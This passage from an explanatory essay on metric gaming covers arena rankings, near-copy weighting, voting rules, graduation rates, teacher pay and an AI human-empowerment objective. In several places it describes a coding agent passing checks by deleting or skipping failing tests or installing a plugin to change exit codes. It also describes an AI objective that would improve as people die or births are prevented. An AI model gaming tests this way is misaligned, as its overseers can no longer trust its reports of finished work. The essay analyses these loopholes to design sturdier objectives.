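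Cardinal benchmarks, which average each model's scores across tasks, avoid this problem because a newcomer does not affect anyone else's average. But they are sensitive to how much each task counts. Suppose A scores 80% and B 60% on a set of yes-or-no questions, while A scores 50% and B 66% on another task. A leads on average, by 65% to 63%. If someone replaces half the answers to the yes-or-no questions with random ones, the scores on that task shrink towards 50%, to about 65% for A and 55% for B. A is still ahead on that task, but B now leads on average, by 60.5% to 57.5%.

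Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change each ranking most. Across seven cardinal benchmarks, rankings were easier to disturb when the benchmark's tasks gave more conflicting evaluations of the models, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.77 depending on how the disturbance was measured. The correlation was weaker for the ordinal benchmarks (0.61 or 0.50), perhaps partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

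They describe this as a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank the models identically, the number of tasks and the choice of rivals don't affect the ranking, but users learn no more from the benchmark than from a single task. If the tasks rank the models differently, the overall order depends on how much each task counts, and adding a model to an ordinal benchmark changes those weights. A developer who wants a broad benchmark therefore probably has to accept a less stable ranking or publish each task's results separately.

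Planners and engineers face a similar problem when they use formal methods to choose among options using several criteria. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, tested 27 combinations of methods and data from published examples. Making a losing option worse left the top choice unchanged in 96.3% of them. But when they split the problem into pairwise comparisons and recombined the results, 48.1% of the combinations failed to reproduce a consistent ranking. In these examples, the top choice was much more reliable than the full ranking.

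### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a way to make Bradley–Terry scores less sensitive to near-copies of competitors. Their method is for reward models, where the competitors are answers instead of AI models.

Suppose readers compare three descriptions of Paris. The one about romance beats the one about food 60% of the time and the one about art 65% of the time. The one about art beats the one about food 70% of the time. Romance has the highest average win rate, at 62.5%, and art has 52.5%. If someone adds three near-copies of the food description, art faces more of the opponents it beats most often. Its average rises to 63% and romance's falls to 61%, so art now ranks first.

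The remedy is to weight each answer by how distinctive it is. If the four food descriptions share the weight that one had before, romance stays in first place. Procaccia and colleagues represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. The weighted win rate of answer x is then

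the sum, over every answer y, of (weight of y) × (share of readers who prefer x to y).

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the result of the ordinary calculation, however close the copy is. With their weights, the change shrinks toward zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof assumes that readers value similar answers similarly and that every pair has enough comparisons to reveal the true win rates. In one of their examples, an answer has a weight of 0.375 before a near-copy is added. The two then have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other answers' weights change only slightly.

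They also tried both methods on real text, using GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of reader. With the ordinary method, romance scored highest before they added near-copies, and art scored highest afterwards. With the weighted method, the scores barely changed. They designed this test to show the problem and say it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice.

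The method requires a good measure of similarity. For text, developers can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. An arena would need a way to measure how similar two models are, and a company could try to evade detection by changing a copy's style just enough to make it look distinct.

### When clones are only approximate

Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule do not need a measure of similarity, but their guarantee covers only perfect clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties there often run several candidates.

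The guarantee disappears as soon as a single voter separates the clones. Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C; 50 rank C, B, A; and one ranks A, C, B. B and C are perfect clones, and only one voter in 101 separates A from B. If A wins and then leaves, B should win, but C beats B by 51 votes to 50. If B wins and then leaves, C should win, but A beats C by the same margin. If C wins and then leaves, B should win, but A beats B, again by 51 to 50. Any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain therefore fails, whichever candidate it elects first. Adding voters equally to the two large groups brings A and B arbitrarily close to being perfect clones without changing this result.

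Delemazure also tried a milder condition, which requires that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With three candidates and no ties for the win, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always meet this condition, and instant-runoff voting meets it if at most a third of the voters separate the clones. With four or more candidates, all three rules can fail however few voters separate them.

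These failures are possible but not typical. Two candidates count as near-clones here if at most a fifth of voters ranked another candidate between them. The table shows how often removing either near-clone left the result essentially unchanged. The second dataset comes from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements on a political topic.

| Rule | Scottish elections | Rankings of AI-written statements |
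|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 94% | 85% |
| Ranked Pairs | 94% | 83% |
| Borda count | 84% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% |

The rules that resist perfect clones also do better with near-clones, by 10 to 14 percentage points. But nobody chose these candidates to exploit a particular rule, so the figures apply better to ordinary elections than to deliberate attacks.

An arena could not easily use instant-runoff voting, because its visitors compare two models at a time and never rank them all. Ranked Pairs needs only the margin between each pair, which an arena already records. But with tens or hundreds of votes per pair, many margins would be uncertain, so an arena that adopted Ranked Pairs to resist clones could make its ranking depend more on luck.

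## Designing objectives that count what was removed

Clone-resistant voting rules protect a ranking from added competitors. Most of the school, hospital and software cases had the opposite problem, in which a weak element was no longer counted. The direct remedy is to keep counting it, as medical researchers already do with patients who drop out of trials.

### Fixing the list in advance

Suppose a drug has unpleasant side effects and no benefits. Of 100 patients who receive it, 80 recover, and so do 80 of the 100 who receive a placebo. But 15 patients stop taking the drug, and only five of them recover. If the researchers count only patients who finished the course, the drug's recovery rate is 75 out of 85, or 88%, and it seems to work better than the placebo.

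Intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by keeping those 15 patients in the drug group's figures, so both recovery rates are 80%.

The method measures the effect of offering a drug, which can differ from the effect of taking it. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% but half the patients never take it, the trial will show a rate of 70%. That figure suits a health service deciding whether to offer the drug, but is less useful to a patient who intends to take every pill. The researchers also need to know what happened to every patient. If they can't trace the 15 who stopped taking the drug, they know only that between 75 and 90 of the 100 recovered.

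The US took a similar approach to high school graduation rates. A 2008 federal rule made states replace their various formulas with a four-year "cohort" rate, starting with the 2010–11 school year. The cohort is everyone who enters ninth grade together, plus pupils who transfer in, minus those who transfer out, emigrate or die. A school needs written confirmation of one of those reasons before it can remove a pupil from the cohort.

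One older type of formula divided the number of graduates by the combined number of graduates and recorded dropouts. Suppose 100 pupils start ninth grade, 70 graduate on time, 10 are recorded as dropouts, and 20 stop attending without anyone recording why. The older formula gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, while the cohort rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%.

According to *States Gird to Report Revised Graduation Rates* (Zubrzycki, 2012), the new method gave graduation rates 20 percentage points lower than before in some states. The U.S. Department of Education's *States Report New High School Graduation Rates Using More Accurate, Common Measure* reports lower rates in 26 states and unchanged or higher rates in 24. It also warns that the old and new figures are not comparable, so a fall doesn't mean that fewer pupils graduated. The size of the fall also doesn't measure how much gaming went on before,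 because the older formulas differed in other ways too.

The cohort rate requires four years of records on individual pupils. Education Week (2012) reported that many states had only recently built data systems that could handle this, and that Idaho, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Puerto Rico had to ask for more time. A school can still raise its rate by persuading a weak pupil to transfer, and it gets no credit for helping a pupil who will need a fifth year.

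Coding benchmarks can set a fixed list more easily. SWE-bench lists by name the tests that each solution must pass, and its scoring program counts a missing test as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by deleting one. But fixed lists go out of date. A programmer who retires an old feature should also delete its tests, and a fixed list would count that deletion as a failure.

### Giving missing elements a score

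To count an element that has been removed, an objective must assign it a score. Suppose the school removes Ada from {2, 5, 6, 7, 10} but still includes her in the calculation, using a score chosen in advance.

| Score assigned to Ada after she leaves | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None, so she no longer counts | 5 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.8 |

Removing Ada now has the same effect as changing her mark from 2 to the assigned score, so it can raise a monotone objective only if that score is above 2.

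A somewhat higher assigned score can still be safe if, as before, removing a pupil takes three hours and tutoring takes one hour per mark. With an assigned score of 4, removing Ada adds two marks to the class total, while spending the same three hours on tutoring adds three. A school judged on its mean would remove her only if the assigned score were above 5.

If a school is judged on its minimum, recording a 0 (the lowest possible score) for each pupil who leaves stops protecting the weakest pupil once anyone has left. Some pupils leave because their parents move house. If Eve leaves for that reason and the school has to record a 0, the mean falls to 4 and the minimum to 0. The school then has no reason to tutor Ada, because the lowest score will be 0 whatever she does, and it has nothing more to lose by removing her.

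Another option is to keep each removed element's last score, a method medical researchers call "last observation carried forward". This is misleading when scores change over time. A patient with a worsening disease who leaves a trial early keeps a healthy score from the first month. A school could also wait to remove Ada until she got a high score by luck.

Economists who assign incomes to people who died prematurely face the same choice, and no single value is right for every purpose. Sometimes the designer wants to reward some removal. In the net score for factual questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one 0. A model with probability q of being right has an expected score of 2q − 1 if it answers, so it should decline when q is below 50%. If a declined answer scored −0.5, the model should decline only when q is below 25%. The value assigned to declining therefore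 sets how confident a model has to be before it answers.

### Totals and pass marks

If all scores are positive, a total discourages deletion even without a fixed list. But anyone who can add elements can raise it. A new pupil who scores 1 adds as much to the class total as an hour of tutoring does for Ada, so a school judged on its total could enroll more pupils and neglect teaching. A coding agent that passes 18 of 20 tests could write two trivial ones and pass 20, the same number as if it had fixed both bugs. A fixed list prevents this, but then the total has no advantage over the mean, because the two always rank outcomes the same way.

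Counting the pupils who reach an absolute standard also removes the gain from deletion. With a pass mark of 6, three of the five pupils pass, and three still pass if Ada leaves. The pass rate would rise from 60% to 75%, so the school has to report the number of passes, not the rate. But to maximize passes, a teacher with three spare hours should spend one on Ben, who needs one more mark. The other two hours can't get Ada from 2 to 6, so this measure gives no credit for spending them on her. If the pass mark were 3, an hour with Ada would add a pass and time spent on Ben would add nothing.

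Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found this pattern in Chicago's public schools after a district reform in 1996 and after No Child Left Behind began in 2002. Each time, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. Evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. The required standard varied between grades and years, and they think their results suggest that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

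Test scores show which pupils gained but not how teachers spent their time. Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher from press coverage whose account fits the scores: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also crossed off those who would pass anyway, which left the pupils near the passing score. Even if every pupil stayed on the roll and counted in the results, teachers could still abandon the weakest.

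C-SAIL, a US research centre on school standards, proposes replacing the single cutoff with an index that has as many performance categories as possible, and giving pupils' growth more weight than their level. If each category is one mark wide and worth one point more than the category below, the index is the total of the marks, and a mark gained by Ada counts as much as a mark gained by Ben. Dividing the index by the number of pupils gives a mean, so a school could again gain by removing Ada.

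In machine learning, the alternative to parity is to require a minimum rate for every group. This requirement has a similar loophole, because developers can meet it by merging a failing group into a larger one.

### Treating an empty list as a failure

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention 0 means success. The widely used Python test runner pytest returns 0 if all the tests it collected passed and 5 if it collected none, according to its *Exit codes* page. An automated system that accepts only 0 will therefore reject an agent's work if the agent has deleted every test.

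This check takes almost no work, but it blocks only the most extreme case. If an agent deletes the two failing tests out of 20, the other 18 pass and the exit code is 0. Even a single passing test is enough to produce that code. In *Unittest*, a discussion on Python's developer forum, a participant describes trying to run a test that did not exist and getting a pass, because an unrelated test file also checked the examples in its own documentation and those examples worked.

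Marking every test as "skip" is another way for an agent to avoid the check. Python's built-in test runner, unittest, also returns exit code 5 when no tests run, but CPython's *GH-113661*, a change to the standard version of Python, made an exception for skipped tests. The developers had introduced the code to catch cases where the runner never found the tests.

The exception is sensible. A contributor to *unittest*, a thread on a Python mailing list, points out that some parts of Python work only on certain operating systems or need graphics hardware, and that their tests have to skip themselves everywhere else. No operating system can run every file in Python's own test suite. A project could instead fix in advance a list of the tests that should run on each system, then compare it with those that did run.

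### Deciding who may leave

All of these safeguards are weaker if the optimizer can edit them. For example, the pytest documentation suggests an add-on for users who want a different exit code when there are no tests. An agent that can change the project's settings could install it.

Someone other than the optimizer can control who belongs to the population. A school district can assign pupils by lottery, a hospital can give each heart patient to whichever surgeon is on duty, and a software team can store its tests where the agent cannot write. This stops the optimizer from removing members directly, but it may still be able to push them out. A school that cannot expel a pupil can still make her miserable enough to leave, and a recommender can drive users away without controlling their accounts.

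A ban on removal can also waste information, because the optimizer is often the first to detect that an element should be removed. The surgeon can see that a patient is too frail for an operation, the teacher notices that a pupil needs special education, and the agent finds the faulty test. The ban would force the surgeon to operate on the frail patient. It seems better to let the optimizer propose a removal and have someone else decide.

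That person needs a way to tell a justified removal from gaming. The size of the change in score doesn't help much, because removing a corrupt record can raise the score as much as removing a struggling pupil. Three precautions are more useful.

- The organisation should set the criteria before anyone sees the results, and apply them to high scorers as well as low ones. If a school excludes pupils who missed more than 30 days, that has to include Eve. A search for faulty tests should likewise cover those that a model passed, or it will mostly find reasons to raise the score.
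- The judge should have no stake in the score and preferably not know it. England's Department for Education, which rules on requests to leave recent arrivals out of a school's results, is at least separate from the school that gains. Independence can be harder to find higher up, since a state that sets the minimum group size also wants its schools to look good.
- The organisation should publish the result with and without the removed elements. The school would report a lowest mark of 5 among current pupils and of 2 if Ada is included. If the two figures lead to the same conclusion, the dispute over her removal doesn't affect it. If they don't, readers know how much depends on the judge.

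If an organisation publishes two figures, people may quote the better one, so it should also say in advance which is the main result. The self-ranking rule for model arenas similarly requires companies to commit to an order for their models before the votes arrive.

### A case for ranks

An optimizer can easily manipulate ranks when it can choose the rivals, but ranks can be useful when an authority controls the comparison groups. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) propose paying teachers based on such ranks.

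For each pupil, the authority forms a comparison set of all the pupils in the school system who started the year at the same level in a similar class. After a year-end test, each pupil gets a percentile score within that set. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these scores. A score of 0.7 means the pupil did at least as well as 70% of the set, so the teacher has in effect won 70% of the contests against teachers of similar pupils.

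Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve have percentile scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Ada has the lowest mark but contributes most to the teacher's total of 2.7, because she did well for someone who started so far behind. Removing any pupil lowers the total. A bonus based on the average would instead reward removing Ben, since that would raise the average from 0.54 to 0.575.

In Barlevy and Neal's basic model, a pupil's skill at the end of the year is

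g(a) + t + αe + ε,

where a is the pupil's starting skill, t is the teacher's effort in teaching the whole class, e is the effort spent tutoring that pupil, α measures how productive tutoring is, and ε is luck. Let R be the value to society of one extra unit of skill, and q the amount by which an extra unit raises a pupil's expected percentile score when the teachers are evenly matched. If the bonus for a full percentile score of 1 is R/q, an extra unit earns the teacher q × R/q, which is exactly R. For example, if a unit is worth $100 and raises the expected score by 0.05, the bonus should be $2,000. The same bonus works for whole-class teaching, because a unit of t raises the skill of every pupil and the teacher is paid for each of them.

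Percentile ranks are useful here because they need no common scale from year to year, so every test can be completely new. Under ordinary test-based pay, the authority must link each new test to the old ones, usually by repeating some questions, and teachers can coach pupils for what they expect to recur. Barlevy and Neal cite reports of two districts where teachers stopped assigning original writing and had pupils look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

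Their result assumes that pupils in a comparison set would do equally well on average with the same teaching, and that the composition of each class is fixed. It therefore doesn't cover a school that moves pupils around, or one that depresses pupils' starting scores so that they are compared with weaker rivals. Like other percentile ranks, the scores can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. Barlevy and Neal suggest tracking that with a separate test that doesn't affect pay. They add that the scheme does nothing to stop outright cheating or to reward qualities that tests leave out, such as curiosity.

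A randomised trial in 216 schools in western China supports the idea. *Pay by Design* reports that teachers on pay for percentile outperformed teachers whose pay depended on their class's average score or average gain. Pupils at all levels of the class gained, unlike in Chicago, where the weakest did not.

### An AI objective that counts people

Holding the population fixed is hardest when the objective covers everyone and the optimizer could affect who exists. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system should maximise an aggregate of people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The paper measures power in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit and someone who can reliably choose among eight has 3.

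To protect the weakest, the objective gives each person a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. At the preferred setting, a person with W bits of power has a penalty of 2^(−W). The system tries to keep the sum of the penalties low, now and in the future. The table starts with three people who have 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Change | Sum of penalties (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.875 |
| The weakest person gains 1 bit | 0.625 |
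| The weakest person falls to 0 bits but still counts | 1.375 |
| The weakest person no longer counts | 0.375 |
| The strongest person no longer counts | 0.75 |
| A fourth person joins, with 10 bits | 0.876 |
| Nobody counts | 0 |

Every penalty is positive, so removing anyone from the sum improves the score, and an empty population scores best. Unlike a minimum or a mean, this objective improves even when the most powerful person is removed.

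Heitzig and Potham's formula uses a fixed set of people, and they leave open both population ethics and the question of who counts as human. If the set stays fixed, the objective heavily penalizes killing. In one of their examples, an AI system can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma, which would leave that person with 0 bits. With their sample numbers, the system would hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step were less than about one in a million. A dead person who stayed in the set at 0 bits or below would count against the system in the same way. But if a developer updated the set to include only living people, which Heitzig and Potham do not propose, each death would remove a penalty and improve the score.

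The follow-up by Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, has the same gap. It requires that adding an "all powerful" person, one with unlimited power, leaves the score unchanged. Adding anyone with less power therefore lowers the score, so the critical level is infinite. Doubling the population without changing anyone's power lowers the score by exactly one bit. An alternative version of the objective first combines each person's power over their lifetime, but it still adds one penalty per person.

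In the main version, each further moment also adds a penalty, so a future that ends early scores better than an otherwise identical one that continues. This does not affect the coma example, where the person remains in the calculation indefinitely. It would matter if a developer let the calculation stop when humanity went extinct.

The published experiment does not test any of this, because its one human could not die and nobody else could be born. The human was behind a locked door in a small simulated grid, and in all five training runs the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way.

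Fixing the set of people at the start would remove the reward for deaths, as long as the dead stayed in the set. But it would leave out everyone born later, so the system would have no direct reason to protect their power. If they were added at birth, every birth would lower the score, which would give the system a reason to prevent births.
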